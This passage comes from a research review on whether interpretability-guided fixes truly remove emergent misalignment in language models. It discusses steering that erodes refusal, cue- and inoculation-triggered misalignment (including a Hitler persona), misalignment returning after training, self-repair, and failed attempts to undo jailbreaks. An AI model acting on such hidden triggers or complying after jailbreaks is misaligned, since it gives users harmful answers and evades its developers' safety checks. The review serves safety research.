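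The extra refusals don't seem to come from disturbing the model in general. When Joad and colleagues steered with refusal-related SAE latents, they got the same joint rise, but random latents had much weaker effects and showed no steady trend.

The direction could represent "this request is harmful" or "decline this request". Steering along it should make the model refuse harmless requests in either case, so this side effect doesn't show which interpretation is right. Directions derived from incomplete or impossible requests also work, which suggests that all these directions share a general push to decline.

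However, the usual refusal direction may come largely from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, rather than from the decision to refuse. The researchers also computed a direction by comparing harmless requests that Gemma had mistakenly refused with harmless requests that it had answered. If the usual direction only controlled whether Gemma refuses, the two directions should be similar, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.10. Noise can't account for this low figure, because estimates of the mistaken-refusal direction from different samples, though less consistent than those of the usual direction, still had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with one another.

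A researcher could test this by asking the steered model whether a harmless request is dangerous. If steering makes the model answer yes, the direction probably carries something about harm. If the model still answers that the request is harmless but refuses it anyway, the direction acts closer to the decision to refuse. The researcher could also check whether the intervention was just too blunt by replacing steering with an edit that scales with the signal already present, such as the one by Chhabra and colleagues, and measuring refusals of harmless requests again.

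### Counting only coherent answers

Some fixes garble a model's answers, and the usual scoring can make this look like an improvement because gibberish doesn't count as misaligned. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are misaligned, and two different fixes each garble some of the answers without improving any.

| | Misaligned | Aligned | Incoherent | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent answers |
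|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Fix that garbles half of all answers | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20% | 40% |
| Fix that garbles 30 misaligned answers | 10 | 60 | 30 | 10% | 14% |

Dividing the number of misaligned answers by all answers makes the first fix appear to halve misalignment. Dividing by coherent answers corrects this, because that fix garbles aligned and misaligned answers equally. But under either calculation, a fix that mostly garbles misaligned answers would still look successful, which might happen if steering disrupts the model most when the target direction is active. The number of coherent, aligned answers is a better guide. It should rise above 60 if a fix turns misaligned answers into good ones, but it never does here.

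Incoherent answers can severely distort the measured rate of harmful behaviour. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful behaviour and measured the share of all answers that were both coherent and harmful. This share was 0.32% at a steering strength of 1, 37.38% at 2.5, 12.78% at 3 and 0% at 5. At the highest strength, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent, so the share could not have exceeded 1.3% however harmful the model had become. Cao and colleagues warn against reading this decline as a return to safe behaviour.

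The same thing happened in Nadaf's injection experiment. When measured misalignment collapsed at an injection strength of 0.50, few answers were still coherent, but 87% of those were misaligned.

### Misalignment caused by steering

Steering can also introduce a new failure. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and measured the average change in their activations on 6,000 coding requests. They then added three times that change to the middle or later layers of the original models. The table gives the share of coherent harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests.

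| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.00% | 11.50% | 18.21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32% | 13.42% | 19.81% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00% | 19.81% | 23.32% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60% | 21.73% | 57.51% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.88% | 1.92% | 11.18% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.24% | 0.64% | 20.45% |

The steered models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned ones in every case, and the same was true on a second benchmark. Vectors from fine-tuning on *secure* code had no comparable effect, so the increase depends on what the vector contains.

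Cao and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but their benchmarks consist of harmful requests, which the original models almost always refused. The experiment therefore mainly measures a loss of refusal, rather than misbehaviour in response to innocent questions.

The results for Gemma and Llama also show that inducing a failure with a vector can reveal little about the model the vector came from. Fine-tuning did not increase the rate at which Llama answered the StrongREJECT requests, yet adding the vector taken from that fine-tuning raised the rate to 20%. Evidently, adding a larger change than fine-tuning made can produce a failure that the fine-tuned model doesn't have. In Qwen3.5-27B, adding the change at its original size had almost no effect.

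Cao and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2025), who found that steering with random vectors or SAE features weakened refusal. They also cite Xiong and colleagues (2026), who found that vectors meant to reduce unnecessary refusals or enforce an output format made models easier to jailbreak. A fix for emergent misalignment that uses steering could likewise make a model comply with more harmful requests, and a test on innocent questions wouldn't detect it.

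Steering along the target direction may also make the model refuse less often. Random vectors can have the same side effect, so this alone doesn't show that the target direction also controls refusal. A researcher should first steer with random vectors that disturb the model's ordinary output as much as the target direction does. Only a loss of refusal beyond what those vectors cause would suggest that the diagnosed mechanism has a second function.

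## Whether the fix holds on new prompts and after more training

Researchers usually test a fix on one set of questions, soon after applying it. Four more tests can show whether the failure is gone, and passing each one makes a different rival explanation of the first success less likely.

| Test | Explanation that a pass makes less likely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts of the same kind | The researcher fitted the fix to particular questions | The failure persists in contexts that the questions don't cover |
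| Prompts resembling the bad training data | The fix changed only the model's default behaviour | The fix works through something other than the diagnosed mechanism |
| Further training on the bad data with the fix in place | Training can easily produce the failure in another way | Longer training or different data would bring it back |
| Deliberate attempts to re-induce the failure | The fix masks the failure, and a small push would restore it | The fix removed a mechanism that had not caused the failure |

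If the fix passes either prompt test, that supports the claim about expression, because the failure then depends on the mechanism in more situations. If the fix survives further training, that supports the claim about formation. None of the tests gives much evidence about whether the mechanism's label is right.

Testing on more held-out prompts of the same kind doesn't help much if the repaired model fails rarely overall but often on certain prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts contain some cue, and the model gives misaligned answers to a quarter of those. Among 800 ordinary prompts, about eight contain the cue and two get a misaligned answer. Most researchers would call a rate of 0.25% a success. If all 800 prompts contained the cue, the same model would give about 200 misaligned answers.

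### Cues from the bad training data

*Conditional misalignment* tests for such cues in models that three common fixes had apparently repaired. The models were asked the eight standard questions as usual, then again with something from the training context added.

One fix was dilution, in which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. Another was corrective training, in which they fine-tuned the models on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. In both cases the cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming.

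The remaining fix changed the requests in the training data so that the bad behaviour looked acceptable. One version used the security-course data from the original work on emergent misalignment. Its cue was a note around each question saying that the user was preparing class materials for legitimate purposes.

| Fix | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
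| Dilution to 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Dilution to 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Dilution to 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Dilution to 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| 10,000 helpful conversations after insecure code | GPT-4o | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a security course | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

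The evidence against dilution is strong. Cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% hardly changed how often GPT-4o misbehaved when the cue was present, and even 5% produced some misalignment. The average also doesn't show irregular results on individual questions. When the user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, for example, misalignment did not rise steadily with the share of insecure code, which the researchers confirmed by training six models at each of three mixtures.

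Corrective training did much better. The researchers collected 100 answers to each question from each of three models, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave none with the same cue, so some misalignment survived, but training on 10,000 conversations had removed nearly all of it, both with and without the cue. Wang and colleagues used about one-seventieth as many examples to bring their insecure-code model close to zero. A model repaired with so few examples could still misbehave when asked for a Python string.

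Betley and colleagues inferred from their control experiment that a model becomes broadly misaligned only when its training answers imply malice. The security-course result changes that interpretation because GPT-4.1 did have some misalignment, which depended on the setting. GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the cue, so the original conclusion is better supported for that model.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The model did as well as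 the original on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a general check of truthfulness would not have revealed the problem.

Adding a cue makes a prompt longer and stranger, which might itself raise the measured rate of misaligned answers. Results from the comparison models make this unlikely. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer with the Python prompt, and copies of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost none with the note about class materials.

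### Triggers left by inoculation prompts

Inoculation prompting, which requests the bad behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards, can leave triggers that are hard to guess. *Conditional misalignment* describes eight copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. The copies later misbehaved under innocent system prompts too, such as one that described the model as "maximally truth-seeking". The rate of misaligned answers varied by system prompt and reached 31%. The innocent prompts had no such effect on the original model or on copies trained on secure code.

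In a second experiment, the training data included 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The researchers asked each copy its name, with a formatting instruction taken from the 90 examples. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated copies called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, nearly every answer named Hitler. Many answers did so even under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". When the researchers trained with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

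Two changes to the training data weakened the triggers. After GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately false trivia answers, 21.6% of its answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, but only 11.6% were if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the written reasoning from the training answers and 3.1% when they kept it. Companies often train a model on answers it wrote itself, with the reasoning included, so the highest rates here may overstate the problem in deployed models.

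A model can learn to tie bad behavior to a trigger even without harmless training examples for contrast. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained only on harmful examples with a trigger still misbehaved mainly when the trigger was present. A fixed inoculation prompt can become a trigger in the same way.

*Conditional misalignment* explains the results by supposing that fine-tuning lowers the loss in two ways. It shifts the model's behaviour in all contexts, and it ties misbehaviour to features of the training context. The three fixes reduce the general shift but can leave the context-dependent misbehaviour in place.

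None of the three is an ablation or acts on a chosen latent, so these results don't show that targeted fixes fail in the same way. They do suggest that targeted fixes should be tested with the cue present, when the models misbehave as broadly as any other misaligned model. For a model trained on bad financial advice, the researcher could ask the usual questions under a system prompt that describes the model as a financial adviser. The result would bear on the diagnosis, because if a persona is responsible for broad misbehaviour, suppressing it should stop the misbehaviour with or without the cue. If suppression works only on the standard questions, the cue must produce the behaviour through some other mechanism.

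### What the test questions cover

Domingues and colleagues found that discrimination rose after insecure-code training, but the standard eight questions did not detect the rise. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same scores on the standard questions could have very different profiles across the eight behaviours.

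If one mechanism drives the whole failure, fixing it should reduce all the elevated behaviours together. If only criminal advice becomes rarer, the mechanism accounts for at most that part of the failure.

For 12 of the benchmark's 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. These control models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the test prompts alone don't explain the misbehaviour of the models trained on bad answers.

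For each fine-tuned model, EMERGE leaves out test items from the training domain, such as requests for malware after training on insecure code. This makes sense for measuring how far misbehaviour spreads, but it also tends to remove the cues that expose conditional misalignment. Testing whether a fix holds therefore requires prompts from both inside and outside the training domain. Dickson (2025), cited by Domingues and colleagues, found that the measured rate of misalignment is also highly sensitive to the format of the answer. The repaired and unrepaired models should therefore answer the same prompts in the same format, or part of the apparent improvement may come from differences between the tests.

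### Misalignment that returned in a second pass

BLOCK-EM, the penalty that keeps 20 latents from strengthening or weakening during fine-tuning, prevented most of the misalignment in a single pass through bad financial advice. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. With the penalty weight λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers to held-out questions were misaligned after two passes. Fine-tuning without the penalty had produced 40% after one pass, though with a different learning-rate schedule.

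Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- **Changed latents.** The model's internal representations shifted, so that the 20 latents no longer stood for what they had before.
- **Other directions.** The layers up to layer 20, where the penalty applies, found other directions in that layer that have the same effect.
- **Later layers.** Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't constrain, learned to produce the misalignment themselves.

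Their evidence that the latents hadn't changed is that the SAE still reconstructed the layer's activations accurately after the extra training. This evidence is fairly weak, because a single latent could have changed its effect on behaviour even though the dictionary as a whole still describes the activations. Steering the retrained model with the original 20 latents would test this more directly.

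The evidence against the later layers is better. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training, the misalignment still returned, so it does not require changes in those layers.

They also took a model in which misalignment had returned and, for every token it wrote, replaced its activation at layer 20 with the original model's activation on the same text. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals. The later layers had also trained on bad advice, but they did not produce misalignment when they received normal input during the answer. Because this test replaced the whole activation, it places the cause at or before layer 20 but does not identify the directions that carry it.

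To look for those directions, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their original search on the model in which misalignment had returned. They found 20 latents at layer 20 that could still induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the retrained one. The sum of the two effects averaged 14 percentage points per latent, compared with 24 for the original set. They then reran the long training while penalising a combined set of old and new latents, and misalignment stayed lower throughout.

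This fits the idea that training had found other directions, but the combined set had 100 latents instead of 20. In the same study's one-pass experiments, penalising more latents generally reduced misalignment, and it made little difference which search the latents came from. A set of 100 latents from the original search alone would be a fairer comparison. If it held misalignment down equally well, the new latents would have no special role in the return of misalignment.

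Alternatively, the original latents could have become active where the penalty didn't apply. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout the long training, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu take to mean that these latents remained suppressed. But it covers only the answers in the financial data, not the prompts or the unrelated questions used to test for misalignment. Measuring the latents on those questions would show whether training created a new route to misalignment or reactivated the old one.

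### Whether another route refutes the diagnosis

The return of misalignment shows that it can form through something other than the 20 penalised latents. Ordinary fine-tuning could still produce it mainly through those latents, since training may have taken another route only because they were penalised.

The delay even supports the weaker claim. With the penalty on, the model learned the financial task at about the usual rate but became misaligned more slowly. If the other routes had been equally easy, training should have used them from the start.

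However, the new latents may have contributed to the failure all along. In that case, the original diagnosis was incomplete, and the penalty did not suppress their contribution. Alternatively, they may be only a backup that ordinary training uses little. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by penalising only the new latents during a single pass. For example, if ordinary training gave 40% misaligned answers, a rate of 38% with the new latents penalised would suggest a backup, while 25% would suggest that ordinary training relies on them too.

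Nadaf's ablation of the persona subspace held up better than the penalty. After two passes, the model trained under ablation gave 0.024% misaligned answers, compared with 25.3% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. One reason may be that ablation removes the subspace from both the prompt and the answer, whereas the penalty only discourages certain changes, and only in the answers. But the ablated model still hadn't learned the narrow bad advice after the second pass, so this result is weak evidence that the persona subspace is the only route to misalignment.

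### Removal or suppression

A repaired model may behave well because the mechanism behind the failure is gone or because it is being suppressed. Nadaf proposes distinguishing these cases by deliberately inducing the failure again and measuring how difficult that is. If an edit has removed the mechanism, inducing the failure should take a stronger push than before, and the model's response should rise less steeply as the push increases.

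Nadaf tried this on an edit to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each layer has two matrices that write into the residual stream. The edit replaced such a matrix W with

W′ = (I − UUᵀ)W

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the persona subspace. The edited matrix can no longer write anything along that subspace. Nadaf edited both matrices in layers 18, 24 and 30, then injected the persona direction into the activations at increasing strengths. The measure was how probable the model found a set of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, so the model didn't write any answers of its own.

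Misalignment began to rise at a strength of 0.15 in both the edited and unedited models, but it rose 1.21 times as steeply in the edited one (interval 1.12 to 1.37). A random vector had no such effect at any strength. When Nadaf extracted the persona direction again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition rather than removed it.

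The result is clear for this edit, but not surprising. The edit changed six of the model's 96 matrices of this kind, so the other 90 could still write into the subspace. Injection also bypasses the edited matrices, because it adds the vector directly to the activations. The later layers that respond to the vector were unchanged, so they could be expected to respond about as strongly as before.

The experiment also started from the original model, which had never had bad training, so it measures whether the edit removed the model's existing *capacity* for misalignment. Testing whether a fix has undone the effect of bad training requires applying the fix to a misaligned model and comparing its threshold with the original model's, which was 0.15.

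| Strength needed to re-induce misalignment in the repaired model | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Well below 0.15 | The bad training left the model easier to misalign, and the fix hides this |
| About 0.15 | The model is as hard to misalign as it was originally |
| Well above 0.15 | The fix also removed some of the capacity that the original model had |

By this standard, a repaired model that needed a strength of 0.15 would have recovered, although it would fail Nadaf's test for removal. The right standard depends on the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is that fine-tuning strengthened a persona, undoing that change is enough, but the fix has to remove the persona if the diagnosis is that its existence makes the model unsafe.

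Nadaf did apply one weight edit to models that were already misaligned, subtracting the part of their fine-tuning changes that lay along the persona subspace. The edit did not selectively reduce broad misalignment in any of three models. But it removed only 0.3% of the total change, so its failure, like that of the filter on weight updates during training, is only weak evidence against the claim that the models depend on the subspace.

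Nadaf also tested the edited original model with a trigger prompt similar to those used in inoculation. The misaligned answers became probable enough to pass the injection test's threshold for re-induction. This resembles the return of misalignment in *Conditional misalignment*, but it is a single measurement in a model that training had not made misaligned. The prompt would probably have some effect on the unedited model too. Giving the same prompt to the unedited original model, and to a misaligned model before and after the edit, would show how much of the failure the edit had left behind.

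## Failed and partial fixes when the diagnosis is right

A fix can fail, or work only partly, even though the researcher has found a real cause. This can happen in at least four ways:

- A second mechanism is enough to produce the failure without the first.
- Another component makes up for the one that the researcher removed.
- The operation misses its target.
- The mechanism helped the failure to form but matters less in the finished model. Nadaf's persona subspace may be an example, since ablating it after fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment.

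### Two causes that are each enough

Suppose two models give harmful advice whenever two internal signals, A and B, add up to more than 1. In the first model, A is 1.2 and B is 1.5, so either signal alone is enough. In the second, A is 0 and B is 1.5, so A doesn't contribute to the failure. A researcher who has diagnosed A as a cause tries removing each signal separately, then both together.

| Removed | Total when A and B both contribute | Harmful advice? | Total when only B contributes | Harmful advice? |
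|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
| A | 1.5 | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
| B | 1.2 | Yes | 0 | No |
| A and B | 0 | No | 0 | No |

Removing A changes nothing in either model, so this failed fix doesn't show whether A is a cause. Removing both A and B doesn't show it either, because the harmful advice then stops in both models. The researcher also has to remove B alone. If the advice continues without B but stops when both are removed, A is a cause.

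*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* calls this situation overdetermination. A graded measure can sometimes detect it. In the first model, removing A lowers the total from 2.7 to 1.5, which might make harmful advice less probable even though the model still gives it. But if the model responded only to the larger signal, removing A would not change any measure of the output.

Training can also add a second cause, as it may have done when misalignment returned in BLOCK-EM despite the penalty.

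### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates one component of a language model, later components often partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each layer contributed to the preferred answer's logit (its score before conversion to probabilities).

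In the examples studied, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. These changes together restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where the effects were strongest.

The ablation worked as intended, since the ablated layer's own contribution fell to about zero when averaged over the replacement prompts. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

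In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found this kind of repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

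They identified two mechanisms of self-repair. One is normalisation, in which the model divides an activation by a measure of its overall size. Removing a component usually makes the activation smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. They roughly estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

The other mechanism is erasure, in which a later component subtracts part of what an earlier one added. If the earlier component adds 1 and the later one subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

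A failed fix may look the same with erasure as with a true backup, but only a backup would hide a large cause. With erasure, the small drop is accurate, because the component was adding only 0.3 overall and the rest of the behaviour came from elsewhere. A backup makes the drop misleadingly small, because the component really was producing the behaviour and something else took over when it was removed.

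### Searching for backups

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, three attention heads help the model write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the model's 2.57 margin for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with these backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

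Their method finds backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads. The score is

growth = effect with the main heads removed − effect with the main heads present

An irrelevant head has little effect either time, while a backup has much more effect the second time. Ranking heads by this score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

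Gong and colleagues also checked whether any equally large disturbance would expose the same backups. They removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for how much they disturbed the output, and the AUROC fell to about 0.40, no better than guessing. The backups seem to be specific to the original three heads. After a failed fix for emergent misalignment, researchers could run the same search with the diagnosed latents in place of those heads.

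### The dose account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components oppose the ablated one all the time, and that much apparent self-repair comes from ablation releasing this opposition rather than from a reaction to damage. Their account generalises the erasure mechanism.

They tested four models from different families on judging statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the model's total effect on the verdict. The researchers called these neurons the core and set their activation to

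a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0, it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at λ = −1, it has the partner's value.

Setting a neuron to zero may be very different from removing its signal. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. To remove the signal, the researcher would set the activation to the midpoint, 5. Setting it to 0 puts it 5 below the midpoint, while the false statement puts it only 1 below. An ablation like this could fail to fix a problem, or create a new one, even if the researcher has found the right neuron.

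At each dose, the researchers measured how much other parts of the model supported or opposed the correct verdict. They describe each part's contribution with a straight line:

E(λ) = baseline + γλ

A part with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it contributes less to the correct verdict as the core's signal grows. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line runs from about −0.9 in the normal model to −0.2 at the midpoint and +0.5 when the core has its partner's value. Someone who compared only the two ends would see the neuron go from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might conclude that it had switched on as a backup.

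The researchers tested 81 directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The researchers chose directions linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for the rest of the model. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

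That test is stronger evidence that the response is gradual than that it is linear. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements and fitting a curve both predicted the responses at intermediate doses better than a straight line did. Beyond λ = −1 the responses levelled off, and the straight line no longer fitted.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the names task, using two of the three main heads as the core. Seven of the ten later heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier research had labelled five of them backups.

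This finding doesn't necessarily contradict a dormant backup. A head with a baseline of 0.1 and a γ of −0.1 contributes nothing at the normal dose and 0.1 at the midpoint, so it would look dormant in the intact model and still fit the line. The accounts differ more over whether the head responds gradually or only once the signal is lost, and the results at intermediate doses favour a gradual response.

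*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, even when nothing was ablated. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, and interventions showed that the later layer adjusted its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the counterweights in the name task.

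The dose account has not been tested on emergent misalignment or lost refusal. Its evidence comes from single-word answers, whereas a misaligned answer develops over many words. If the account applies to these failures, researchers could measure the counterweights before attempting a fix and predict how much of the failure should remain. A failed fix would then be informative if much more of the failure remained than they predicted.

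### Four failed attempts to restore refusal

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried to restore refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat after jailbreak prompts, rather than fine-tuning, had removed it. They paired 30 jailbreaks, four of which worked, with harmless prompts. One pair began with a request to explain gravity, then moved to falling and then to making a building collapse.

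For each prompt, the researchers built an attribution graph, a map of how internal features influence one another and the next token. The features came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the computation of an MLP component. The researchers looked for features active on the jailbreak that had no counterpart on the harmless prompt. In each of the four cases where the jailbreak succeeded, they set the three features with the largest increase in activity to zero, but this never restored refusal.

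Wagle and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. They suggest that jailbreaks spread their effect over many features, and that other features become more active when a few are ablated. Their evidence for this compensation is a preliminary analysis that they do not show.

A simpler explanation is that they ablated the wrong features. They chose features by activity rather than by influence on the answer, which they acknowledge is a weakness. They also searched only the first six of the model's 32 layers. In two of those layers, the transcoders explained 21% and 44% of the variation in the MLP's output, so the features they could ablate left out much of what the model computed there.

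The gravity case fits this explanation better. Only three new features appeared, so ablating the top three removed all of them. If the effect was spread over many features, the search must not have counted most of them as new. In the other cases, a third possibility is that the researchers ablated too few features. They report that the top three captured only about 15% of the new activity, so the rest may have been enough to produce the effect without any compensation.

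Three further experiments would help to separate these explanations.

| Experiment | If other features compensate | If many features each contribute a little | If the features were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the three features and hold all others at their earlier values | Refusal returns | No refusal | No refusal |
| Ablate all the new features | Refusal returns if the backups are among them | Refusal returns | No refusal |
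| Ablate three features chosen for their effect on the answer | Probably no refusal | Probably no refusal | Refusal returns |

The attribution method that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used for misaligned answers could supply the features for the last experiment. Each experiment would also need longer outputs. The published examples stop after ten tokens, and one of the successful jailbreaks begins "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which could easily be the start of a refusal. The researchers say that longer versions of the gravity answer continue with technical content. Still, if they judged the ablated model on equally short outputs, they could have missed later refusals.

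### When a failed fix counts against the diagnosis

A failed fix is strong evidence against a diagnosis when the diagnosis predicted a large effect and the researcher has verified that the fix removed the suspected cause and tested for backup mechanisms.

Verifying the removal means measuring the mechanism while the model writes its answer, including in later layers that might restore it. It also helps to check the operation on a case where it should work, as Davide and Collovà did with Minerva. For a mechanism whose signal varies around a non-zero midpoint, the researcher should try several doses as well as zero.

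To test for backups, a researcher should repeat the fix with the likely backups removed too. They should also remove the backups alone, for the reason given in the example with A and B, and run a matched random control for the combined removal. They should settle the list of backups in advance. Otherwise, they could defend any diagnosis indefinitely by proposing another backup after each failed fix.

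The size of the predicted effect matters because a diagnosed cause may be meant to explain all of a failure or only part of it. If a persona is supposed to contribute to misalignment, a fall in misalignment from 30% to 25% is compatible with the diagnosis. If the persona is supposed to be the only cause, the same result counts heavily against the diagnosis, provided the other two conditions hold.

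The odds calculation also works for a failed fix, using the probabilities of failure instead of success. Suppose the diagnosis has a prior probability of 0.3, and the fix would work 5% of the time if the diagnosis were false. If backups and poor targeting mean the fix would work only 30% of the time if the diagnosis were true, failure lowers the diagnosis's probability to 0.24. If careful checks raise that 30% to 95%, failure lowers it to 0.02.

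The four refusal experiments are much closer to the first case. The ablated features accounted for a small share of the new activity, and nobody removed the possible backups. Even without those problems, zero successes in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 53% (the 95% upper limit). The result is weak evidence against the idea that new features cause jailbreaks, and equally weak evidence that the model compensates for losing them.
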